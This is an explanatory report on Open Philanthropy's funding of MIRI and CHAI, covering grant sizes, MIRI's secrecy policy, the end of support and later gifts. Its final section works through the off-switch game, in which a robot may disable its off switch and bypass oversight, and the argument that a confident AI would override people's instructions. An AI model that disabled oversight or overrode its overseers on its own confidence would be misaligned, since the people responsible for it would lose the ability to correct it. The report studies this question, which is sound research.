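Open Philanthropy said it chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement and preserve its hits-based philosophy. Averaging amounts is still a compromise, because the theory group gets only a third of what it should if E is right that it deserves $6 million, and twice what it should if the others are right.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose E thinks the theory group should get $2 million and expects everyone else to vote for $1 million. E can bring the average to $2 million by voting for $6 million. Under majority rule, the larger vote would have made no difference. Members who had just discussed the grantees could probably guess how their colleagues would vote. They may have trusted one another not to take advantage of this, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether it had any safeguard.

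An average is also hard to explain. None of the five members in the example voted to give the theory group $2 million, so none of them could say why that was the right amount. The funder would have to publish the reasons for each vote to justify the amount in public.

### The two grants

In April 2019, MIRI (2019) announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from the committee's first round, on top of the last $1.25 million payment from the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI thus rose from $1.4 million in 2018, including the $150,000 retraining grant, to about $2.31 million in 2019. That November, Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to the new grant, bringing it to $2,652,500, but did not publish a reason for the increase.

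Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI's planned activities under the 2019 grant were alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. It gave no new assessment of the research, writing only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups and that the committee's combined judgements had determined the amount. It repeated this explanation for the 2020 grant, which also covered two years.

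The past write-ups were from 2016 and 2017, so the published case for giving MIRI $7.7 million depended on opinions of work MIRI had finished by 2016.

Open Philanthropy used the same wording to explain two grants totalling $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and, with a small change, a $450,000 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The brief write-ups are therefore not evidence that its private opinion of MIRI had changed.

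Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was not providing the level of "accountability, oversight and vetting" that it ideally wanted, and that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. Donors could easily make that mistake about MIRI. In 2016, after a long review, Open Philanthropy had chosen $500,000 as the amount that best signalled its attitude. A donor who read the 2020 grant in the same way would have concluded that its opinion of MIRI had risen enormously, but Open Philanthropy said the pros and cons were about the same.

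Ben Delo's expected share of the 2020 grant was $1.46 million, or about 19 percent. Karnofsky had announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019) that Delo would initially provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to allocate to work on the long-term future.

Karnofsky later added that Open Philanthropy had abandoned the plan after legal charges against Delo and had never received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid in full for the grants that Delo had been expected to help fund. Good Ventures still lists an amount for MIRI that leaves out Delo's share. Moskovitz and Tuna may have paid that share by another route, or Good Ventures may not have updated its record.

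### A larger share of a larger budget

MIRI based its figure of roughly 60 percent for 2020 and 2021 on $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, which included the second half of the original 2019 grant:

$7,703,750 + $1,056,250 = $8,760,000

$8,760,000 ÷ 2 = $4,380,000 a year

The total is a round number, though neither part is. Open Philanthropy may have chosen a total for the two years and subtracted what it had already promised, but it did not say so.

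If $4.38 million was 60 percent of MIRI's average annual budget, that budget was about $7.3 million. This fits the forecast MIRI (2019) had given donors a few months earlier, which was to spend $6.8 million in 2020 and more in 2021 as it hired researchers. Open Philanthropy's share would then have been about 64 percent in 2020 and lower in 2021.

The next table compares these figures with those for earlier years. The 2018 and 2019 amounts are general support payments, and the spending figures come from MIRI (2018) and MIRI's later fundraising appeal.

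| Period | Open Philanthropy's support per year | MIRI's spending or budget per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $1.8–2 million, expected | 25–28% |
| 2018–2020, as planned in 2017 | $1.25 million | $2.5 million | 50% |
| 2018 | $1.25 million | About $3.5 million | About 36% |
| 2019, without the November addition | $2.31 million | About $6 million | About 38% |
| 2019, if all of the addition arrived that year | $2.85 million | About $6 million | About 47% |
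| 2020–2021 | $4.38 million | About $7.3 million, predicted | 60% |

MIRI grew much faster than the 2017 plan had assumed, so Open Philanthropy's share of its budget fell below half before it rose. In 2020, half of MIRI's predicted budget was $3.65 million a year. Most of the increase therefore fits Open Philanthropy's earlier aim of funding about half, but the grant exceeded that half by $730,000 a year. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it went over its preferred limit. Committee members discussed how much more money each organisation could use, but averaging their votes would not by itself keep a grant below half of a budget.

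A grantee's budget is also a poor guide to its needs, because the budget partly depends on how much donors give. After unexpectedly generous donations in 2017, MIRI ran more workshops, raised some salaries and paid more for senior staff. Its 2018 spending reached the $3.5 million it had predicted for 2019. A funder that always pays half of the budget will give more whenever other donors do, even if its opinion of the work stays the same.

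Other institutional donors gave MIRI far less in 2020. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on existential risks, gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from donations by the effective altruism community, gave $100,000. MIRI therefore depended more on Open Philanthropy than before. Open Philanthropy's preference for providing no more than half of an organization's budget was supposed to prevent this kind of dependence.

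### Research kept private by default

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI had spent about two years expanding a new line of research alongside agent foundations. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments that reduce their errors. Gradient descent can produce very capable systems that nobody fully understands, and MIRI wanted a method that would be transparent and easier to align from the start, even if it was slower and less efficient. It kept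 the technical details private.

Soares worried that a successful theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He used two comparisons to explain why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper bound for each answer, so users know how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. Soares did not know which of these MIRI's results would resemble, so he favoured long delays before releasing them.

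Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding some ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas could be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time away from research, and Soares doubted outsiders gained much from it. He compared MIRI's current work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which were of limited use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

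The argument that publishing would be dangerous is much stronger for someone who expects MIRI's research to succeed. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubted that agent foundations would matter much to practical AI. If they were right, and the same was true of the new research, publishing it was unlikely to speed up AI development. Keeping it secret would then have done little for safety and made it harder for others to find mistakes.

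Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from other scientists and find it harder to recruit and collaborate with people. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it needed money and outreach less urgently. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had presumably reduced the need for money, making it easier for MIRI to adopt a policy that left donors with less evidence about its work.

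### What outsiders and the committee could judge

MIRI continued to publish some research. In 2019 its staff helped write a major paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, about how training can produce a system whose own goal differs from the one its developers trained it to achieve. *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading academic journal, accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein. The acceptance supports Dewey's opinion that MIRI did good work in that area. But MIRI warned that the research it described in public did not necessarily represent all of its research.

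Donors could also see MIRI's efforts to find and train people. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018 and eight more in 2019, and planned ten for 2020. According to MIRI, the workshops had led to a good number of hires at MIRI and other AI safety organisations. This was the sort of benefit Open Philanthropy had hoped for in 2016. However, Soares had written in the 2018 announcement that MIRI now aimed to make direct progress on alignment and was not focused on building the field.

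Outsiders had little information about the private research except MIRI's own reports. Near the end of 2019, Soares told donors that progress that year had been "slower than expected". He felt less confused each week, but he was disappointed by how much time he had spent sorting out his own confusions, and he had expected more exciting results sooner. He still thought they would come before long. Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to MIRI in February 2020, and late that year MIRI's leaders concluded that the new research had largely failed.

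Open Philanthropy said only that committee members reviewed what the organisations submitted, and neither it nor MIRI specified what MIRI had submitted, so it is not known whether the committee saw any of the private work. Soares had left open the possibility of sharing findings with selected groups, so members may have seen some of them. If they did, their votes reflected evidence that outsiders could not check. Otherwise, they greatly increased MIRI's funding based on its people, its public work and its own description of its progress.

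Most of Open Philanthropy's advisors had not been excited by MIRI's older research, and they might well have remained sceptical even if they had seen the new research. Soares wrote that people who were not excited by logical induction or MIRI's decision theory would probably not be excited by the new work. He also acknowledged that the case for its progress rested mainly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

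In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. It does not appear to have published such a reassessment. The 2017 renewal came before the two years were up, and Open Philanthropy published no new assessment with the committee grants. In its account of its work in 2019, it mentioned continuing to support MIRI and Ought, another AI safety organisation.

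The committee may have reassessed MIRI in private. It is hard to tell whether MIRI had met the conditions for renewal that Open Philanthropy set in 2016. One was a stronger case, easier to evaluate, that its research was relevant, but MIRI's secrecy made its newer work harder to evaluate. A much looser condition was new positive impact of some other kind. The workshops and *Risks from Learned Optimization* could have met it, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether they had.

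## How the general support ended

The two-year grant of February 2020 was the last general support Open Philanthropy is known to have recommended for MIRI. There is no sign of an exit grant, a final payment that gives an organisation time to replace a departing funder, and Open Philanthropy published no reason for stopping. Neither side appears to have said in public whether MIRI asked for a renewal or Open Philanthropy offered or refused one. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what the two organisations did and said in other contexts.

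Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee that had set the amount in February 2022, the month the grant's term ran out. Two teams replaced it, one building capacity for work on global catastrophic risks and the other supporting effective altruism projects in global health and wellbeing. The committee's members had averaged their votes on MIRI in 2019 and 2020, but they would not have decided on a renewal that way.

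### MIRI changes course

By then MIRI had changed greatly since the committee funded it. MIRI (2024) dates the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, when its private research had failed to produce what its leaders hoped for. It spent 2021 and 2022 reconsidering its strategy. It concluded that all alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent a disaster, and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. In 2023 it began to move into public communication and governance research.

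MIRI's agent foundations work lasted a little longer than the rest. Abram Demski, who worked on it, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. He had been out of work for just over a month, and the discussions that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time that year. He planned to continue independently with research on "tiling agents", the study of when a system that can modify itself will keep its safety-relevant properties. This research grew out of the problem Fallenstein and Kumar had worked on in 2015. He applied for grants and set up a page where readers could pay him directly.

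Demski also described the effects of MIRI's secrecy, which had made it hard for donors to judge the organization. Soares had argued in 2018 that closed research let people think more freely. Demski found that it left him somewhat burned out, and he thought the lack of outside feedback slowed the work significantly. He wrote that MIRI staff had always assumed something would happen if they discovered something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. This is one researcher's account, and he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed about the effect on speed.

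In 2025 MIRI's best-known product was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) describes a communications team of about seven full-time people, including both authors. It also describes a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research.

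| Date | MIRI | Open Philanthropy and its main donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Spends $7.7 million, its highest total; starts to scale back alignment research late in the year | Open Philanthropy recommends $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021 | Continues to scale back and starts to reconsider its strategy | The last grant is still running |
| 2022 | Spends $5.4 million, its lowest total since 2019 | The grant's term ends and the committee closes, both in February |
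| 2023 | Turns towards communications and governance | No new grant to MIRI known |
| 2024 | Closes the agent foundations team | Good Ventures leaves several areas of work |
| 2025 | Holds its first fundraiser in six years, in December | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving in November |
| 2026 | Announces a $10 million gift | Dustin Moskovitz is the donor |

### How much MIRI needed another grant

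MIRI had little need for money when the last grant ran out. It said in 2024 that it had not needed to raise funds for some time because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and its research ambitions were smaller. That support must have included Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million.

The published figures give an idea of how comfortable MIRI was. Its annual spending from 2019 to 2023 stayed between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, and it projected $5.6 million for 2024. The three years after the grant ended therefore cost it:

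- at least $5.4 million + $5.4 million + $5.6 million = $16.4 million
- at most $5.4 million + $7.7 million + $5.6 million = $18.7 million

MIRI still expected to have $16 million left at the end of 2024, so its reserves at the start of 2022, plus its income and investment gains over the next three years, totalled between $32.4 million and $34.7 million. That was about six years' spending at the 2022 rate, and MIRI generally aimed to hold only two years' worth in reserve. Part of the total came from stock market gains in 2024, so MIRI could not have counted on all of it in 2022. But if Open Philanthropy had applied its old preference for funding half of a budget, it would have offered about $2.7 million a year to an organisation that was shrinking and could fund itself.

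This explanation fits 2022 and 2023 well, but later years less well. MIRI planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped it because its expenses were low and its investments did well. In December 2025, it expected to end the year with $10 million after spending about $7.1 million. It wanted $16 million because it expected a budget of around $8 million for 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, it told donors that it did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund communications and policy work. MIRI probably would not have written that if Open Philanthropy, formerly its largest institutional funder, had promised it money.

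### The end of the research

The change in MIRI's work also removed much of the published case for supporting it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had justified a larger grant on the grounds that MIRI's unusual research might turn out to be extremely valuable. By 2022 MIRI's own leaders did not expect that research to succeed in time. Renewing general support in February 2022 would have left MIRI free to do other work, but it had not yet decided what that work would be.

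There were still arguments for another general support grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had valued MIRI partly for benefits that were hard to foresee, and for its pessimism about standard approaches to safety. Both reasons still applied after the research failed. A funder that gave them enough weight could have paid MIRI's staff to look for a new strategy.

The decline of MIRI's research and its lack of need for more money are hard to separate. Once MIRI scaled back its research, it employed fewer people, so its money lasted longer. Together, these two factors are enough to explain why Open Philanthropy made no new grant to MIRI in 2022, even if none of its staff had changed their minds.

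### The old doubts

Open Philanthropy's doubts that agent foundations would do much to make AI safer cannot alone explain why it ended its general support for MIRI, because it had those doubts from the beginning and its support still rose over four years. When it announced the 2017 increase, it recalled its "strong reservations" about MIRI's agenda. Its yearly support for MIRI rose again in 2019 and 2020.

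The sceptics' arguments may have mattered more once MIRI itself said that its research had not worked. Donors who had backed MIRI in case the sceptics were wrong now had less reason to hope so. This did not vindicate every sceptical argument, since MIRI's main complaint was that the work had gone too slowly, whereas the technical advisors had mostly doubted that it would be relevant.

The end of the committee could have had a similar effect, because averaging members' views had given weight to anyone who was alone in strongly favoring a grant. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that staff disagreed a lot about which grants were good enough to recommend, and that they had never decided by majority vote. He did not describe how they settled such disagreements. If the new teams required the person responsible for a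 grant to believe in it, MIRI might have received nothing, even with the same staff opinions that had earlier led to $7.7 million in funding. No published evidence shows that this happened.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

Yudkowsky has proposed a different reason for MIRI's difficulties with Open Philanthropy, which is that the funder expected advanced AI to arrive late and estimated the danger as low. He made this argument in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, published on 20 December 2025. He asked readers for evidence against it because he had been saying it in private and thought the people he criticised should have a chance to reply.

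His example on timing was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She based this on biological comparisons, including the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the total that all animal brains performed during evolution. The requirement falls as methods improve, while the amount developers can afford rises, and transformative AI becomes feasible when the two meet.

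A simplified version shows how much depends on the starting estimate. Let R be the computation required with 2020 methods and C the amount a developer could afford in 2020. Suppose better methods halve the requirement every two years and affordable computation doubles every two years. The gap between them then halves every year, so the waiting time in years is:

t = log₂(R ÷ C)

Multiplying R by 1,000 adds about ten years, since 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰. Cotra's median requirements ran from about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations for the lowest yardstick to about 10⁴¹ for the highest. At these invented rates, those two requirements would give dates 43 years apart. The forecast therefore depends largely on how much weight each yardstick gets.

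Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired the report, recalled entering his own numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to distrust the method. He thought that if the same model could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, people were starting from an intuition and choosing numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuition. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, but considered this model useful for refining those beliefs.

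Yudkowsky's other example was a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, which put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky criticized it for the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", the mistake of dividing an event into many steps, giving each a modest probability and multiplying them into a very small one. In a hypothetical case with six steps, a 60 percent chance at each step gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent. An 80 percent chance at each step gives 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. Someone who is a little too doubtful at each step will therefore be far too doubtful about the result. The arithmetic does not show that Carlsmith made this mistake, since a long sequence of uncertain steps can in fact be unlikely.

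### What people close to Open Philanthropy replied

In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a participant who seemed to know the staff well said that many of them had put the risk above 10 percent and the median date for AI's arrival less than 30 years away. The participant said many also gave extra attention to scenarios where AI arrived early and was hard to align, because they thought they could do more good there, and had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had been aimed at such scenarios. If so, a funder could publish a 30-year median and still spend as though AI might come much sooner.

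Others pointed to work that Open Philanthropy had under way before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the cut-off Yudkowsky had set. One participant had helped build the model behind Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI might advance. They said the basic argument, which pointed towards shorter timelines, was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. The report came out two months after ChatGPT because it first went through a year of checking and review.

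Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists in Oxford, and the evidence against this claim was more specific. Someone who ran a private exercise in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, listed the dates by which eight people thought there was an even chance of AGI: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median was 2034, only 17 years away at the time.

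A participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisors. The speakers took short timelines seriously but did not want anyone to say so, because they feared that publicity would attract new developers to AI without persuading them of the danger. The recollection is evidence that people near Open Philanthropy held less complacent views than those in its reports, but it also supports Yudkowsky's complaint about which views the public got to hear.

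Yudkowsky was not satisfied. He thought the staff were earnest but had underestimated how hard it was to keep their beliefs from drifting towards what suited their funders and friends. He also said that all the prize money in Open Philanthropy's contest for criticism of its views had gone to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. A participant answered that most of the outside world had been further off. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra's report had forecast runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Open Philanthropy looks better than most forecasters of its time by that comparison, but it may still have ignored better arguments.

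### Whether those beliefs cost MIRI its funding

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative, that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on a worldview of that sort, and that MIRI should expect to address those premises if it wanted money. This is the closest thing in public to a statement about MIRI's prospects of renewal. Yudkowsky did not date the conversation, but it must have come after Cotra's 2020 report. He did not say that MIRI then applied or was turned down.

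Even if he remembers correctly, those beliefs did not obviously count against the research Open Philanthropy had been funding. By Dewey's reasoning, a funder that did not expect AGI until 2050 had more reason to fund agent foundations than one that expected it by 2030. A low estimate of the danger reduces the value of all safety research, yet Open Philanthropy kept funding other kinds.

The beliefs would much better explain an objection to MIRI's later campaign to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent is unlikely to pay for such a campaign. MIRI turned to it in 2023, a year after the last grant's term ended, so disagreement about it could have prevented a new grant but cannot have ended the last one.

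Muehlhauser's posts suggest that some of this disagreement was narrower than Yudkowsky thought. Muehlhauser stressed that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view. Since 2010 he had personally thought that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or be severely disempowered, though he became more agnostic when he took other people's opinions into account. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly about how confident anyone could be in forecasts about poorly understood technology. He wanted people who held MIRI's view to argue for it loudly and often, but he credited most concrete progress to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. Someone with these opinions could reasonably have recommended a grant to the new MIRI or decided against it.

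Yudkowsky's complaint was mainly about how Open Philanthropy had reasoned and which ideas it had promoted. The size of MIRI's grants was a small part of it, and he did not claim that more money would have solved the problem. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that, in hindsight, nothing either MIRI or Open Philanthropy had tried had changed the expected outcome.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

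In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work, which together had received less than 5 percent of its annual grants. Open Philanthropy announced the decision and apologised to the affected grantees. It did not publish a full list of the areas, but it said Good Ventures would not fund research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, which staff had hoped to explore.

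The dispute that followed was largely about the rationality community, a loose group that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong and lost its funding. He argued that Good Ventures was excluding people because of their associations, however useful their work on AI risk might be. Moskovitz answered that he could not know every grantee and could not escape responsibility for them. He said he had tried to make finer distinctions, had been unhappy with the results and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. He did not want to be "responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed likely to do good on balance.

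MIRI was close to that community, and Habryka named it among the organisations that he believed could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures appears to have confirmed this. The decision also came too late to have caused the original break. The podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* reports his claim that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. By then, MIRI's last grant had been over for more than a year. The host warned that the episode was one-sided because Open Philanthropy had sent only a written response.

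The withdrawals could still have discouraged MIRI from applying in 2024, or Open Philanthropy's staff from recommending it. But Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly took proposals that did not suit Good Ventures to other donors, giving policy work on the political right as an example. His colleagues could have tried the same for MIRI if they had been keen to support it. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again willing to consider work on digital minds and some of the other areas it had avoided.

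### The $10 million gift of 2026

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser had a target of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million, with $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on the long-term future. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI announced both gifts in June 2026.

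Moskovitz's gift is larger than any grant Open Philanthropy recommended to MIRI, and about two thirds of all the general support from 2016 to 2020. MIRI had expected to hold $10 million at the end of 2025. The fundraiser and the two gifts bring that to about $26 million, enough for a little over three years at the $8 million it expected to spend in 2026. MIRI said that its reserves had roughly tripled and that it could now hire more confidently and carry out ambitious plans.

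MIRI named Moskovitz himself as the donor, not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, and did not mention any restriction on how it could use the money. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving. A gift through Good Ventures might therefore have involved Coefficient Giving's staff, but it is not known whether they were involved in this one. Moskovitz does not seem to have published his reasons. The gift is good evidence that by early 2026 he had no fixed objection to supporting MIRI, whatever he had thought in 2024, but it is not evidence that Coefficient Giving's staff had changed their assessment.

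It also does not mean that he had started funding theory again. For 2026, MIRI budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which included most of its governance work. If MIRI spent the $10 million in the same proportions, about $2.8 million would go to research, and only part of that to any technical work on alignment. MIRI's agent foundations team, which Open Philanthropy had once helped to fund, had closed two years earlier.

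## Grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, the same month as its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant eleven times as large to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI is the closest comparison to MIRI from those years because some of its research also concerned the mathematics of keeping advanced AI under human control. But CHAI was part of a major university and was led by Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks.

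### The grants and their stated reasons

The founding grant was $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.11 million a year. Open Philanthropy (2016) justified it mainly as a way to build the field of AI safety. It expected CHAI to help researchers learn about the subject and perhaps choose it as a career, and to let those already committed spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded academic centre would establish the subject within machine learning. Open Philanthropy's unfinished research into how philanthropists had built other fields suggested that successful efforts very often included new academic centres.

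Russell himself was another reason. Open Philanthropy thought he was more focused on the risks it cared about than any other comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It also considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

Russell estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. If Open Philanthropy had paid its grant in equal yearly amounts, it would have covered 56 to 74 percent of the first year's budget, more than the half it usually preferred to provide. Russell had other grants, but most of that money was already committed or soon would be, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because competition for those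 grants was intense.

Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50 percent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The forecast did not include any research results.

The table lists the founding grant and later support, including money for CHAI that went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

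| Award date | Amount | Term | Recipient and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years | CHAI: launch |
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Not stated | BERI: services for CHAI, and BERI's core staff |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | Two years | CHAI: research by graduate students and postdocs |
| Probably November 2019 | $705,000 | Two years | BERI: continued work with CHAI, including a year's support for machine learning researchers |
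| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five years | CHAI: more research and student training |
| Probably February 2022 | $1,126,160 | Not stated | BERI: a computing cluster for CHAI |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Two years | BERI: interns at CHAI |
| **CHAI directly** | **$17,710,796** | | |
| **All listed grants** | **$20,445,846** | | |

The two probable dates are inferred from what Open Philanthropy wrote about later grants. The table leaves out another BERI grant from January 2019, so the full total is higher. The dates of the direct grants come from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

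The grants to BERI point to a disadvantage of working in a university. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) explains that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI could hire web developers, event staff or research engineers for CHAI. MIRI, as an independent nonprofit, could hire such people itself.

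The 2021 renewal more than doubled CHAI's annual support, to about $2.39 million. Open Philanthropy explained very briefly that a larger commitment over several years would let CHAI expand its research and student training. It changed the published amount in April 2024 without giving a reason. Beckstead, who had led the 2016 investigation of MIRI, also investigated this grant.

The five-year renewal from January 2021 runs until about January 2026. Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to Berkeley includes no later grant to CHAI itself, and there is no known renewal for 2026. The foundation continued to support related work at the university, recommending $775,000 in February 2025 for the laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding investigators.

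### Assistance games

Russell thinks the usual way of designing AI is fundamentally mistaken. In what he calls the standard model, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, uses social media as an example. He thinks systems that choose what people see to maximise "engagement" have pushed users towards extremes, because engagement was only a rough substitute for what people wanted.

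CHAI's alternative has three principles. The machine's only objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is uncertain what that future is. It learns about people's preferences from their behavior.

An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. Its two players, a person and a machine, receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows their own preferences, while the machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

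Suppose a household robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants a tidy desk or wants everything left where it is. Owners who like a tidy desk put their papers away 80 percent of the time, and the others do so 20 percent of the time. If the robot sees the owner put the papers away once, the probability that the owner wants a tidy desk rises to:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

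If the robot sees the same thing on another day, the probability rises to about 94 percent. The owner also has a reason to make their preferences obvious, because both players gain when the robot guesses correctly. CHAI's researchers have studied versions of the game in which the person deliberately teaches the robot and the robot takes this into account.

CHAI researchers have also applied the idea to instructions. An engineer who trains a delivery robot on paved paths might reward it for speed and forget to mention flower beds. A robot that took the reward literally would drive across a flower bed if that were faster. In CHAI's approach, called inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted, reliable mainly in the situations the engineer had in mind. It would therefore be cautious about driving on flowers.

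### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell used the same approach to study when a machine would let someone switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once and bypass human oversight, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether to let it go ahead or switch it off.

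Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows which value is correct.

- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Wait for the person:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot should wait, because the person will stop it whenever the action would do harm. It leaves the switch alone without being programmed to obey, because the person's decision contains information the robot lacks. If U is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of either alternative.

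This result holds only if the robot's objective is the person's benefit, waiting has no drawback, and the robot is uncertain whether the action is good. The person must also know whether it is good and act on that knowledge, though *The Off-Switch Game* requires only that they be somewhat rational.

How rational the person must be depends on how confident the robot is. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in the example above is worth:

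0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than the 2 points from acting at once only if e is less than 0.4. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better than acting only if e < 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely to make a mistake than the robot would be if it went ahead. A robot that is 60 percent sure will defer to someone who is wrong less than 40 percent of the time, but if it is 99 percent sure, the person must be wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

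The main objection to the theory follows from this arithmetic. A machine in an assistance game is supposed to learn what people want, and the more it learns, the less reason it has to defer to them. Once it is nearly certain, it will override anyone who makes even occasional mistakes.

One reply is that a machine that has learned correctly should sometimes override people. If its 99 percent confidence is justified, it will do more good by acting than by deferring to someone who is wrong 5 percent of the time. CHAI's *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) similarly concluded that the best performance requires neither perfect obedience nor perfect stubbornness. Russell inferred from this that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

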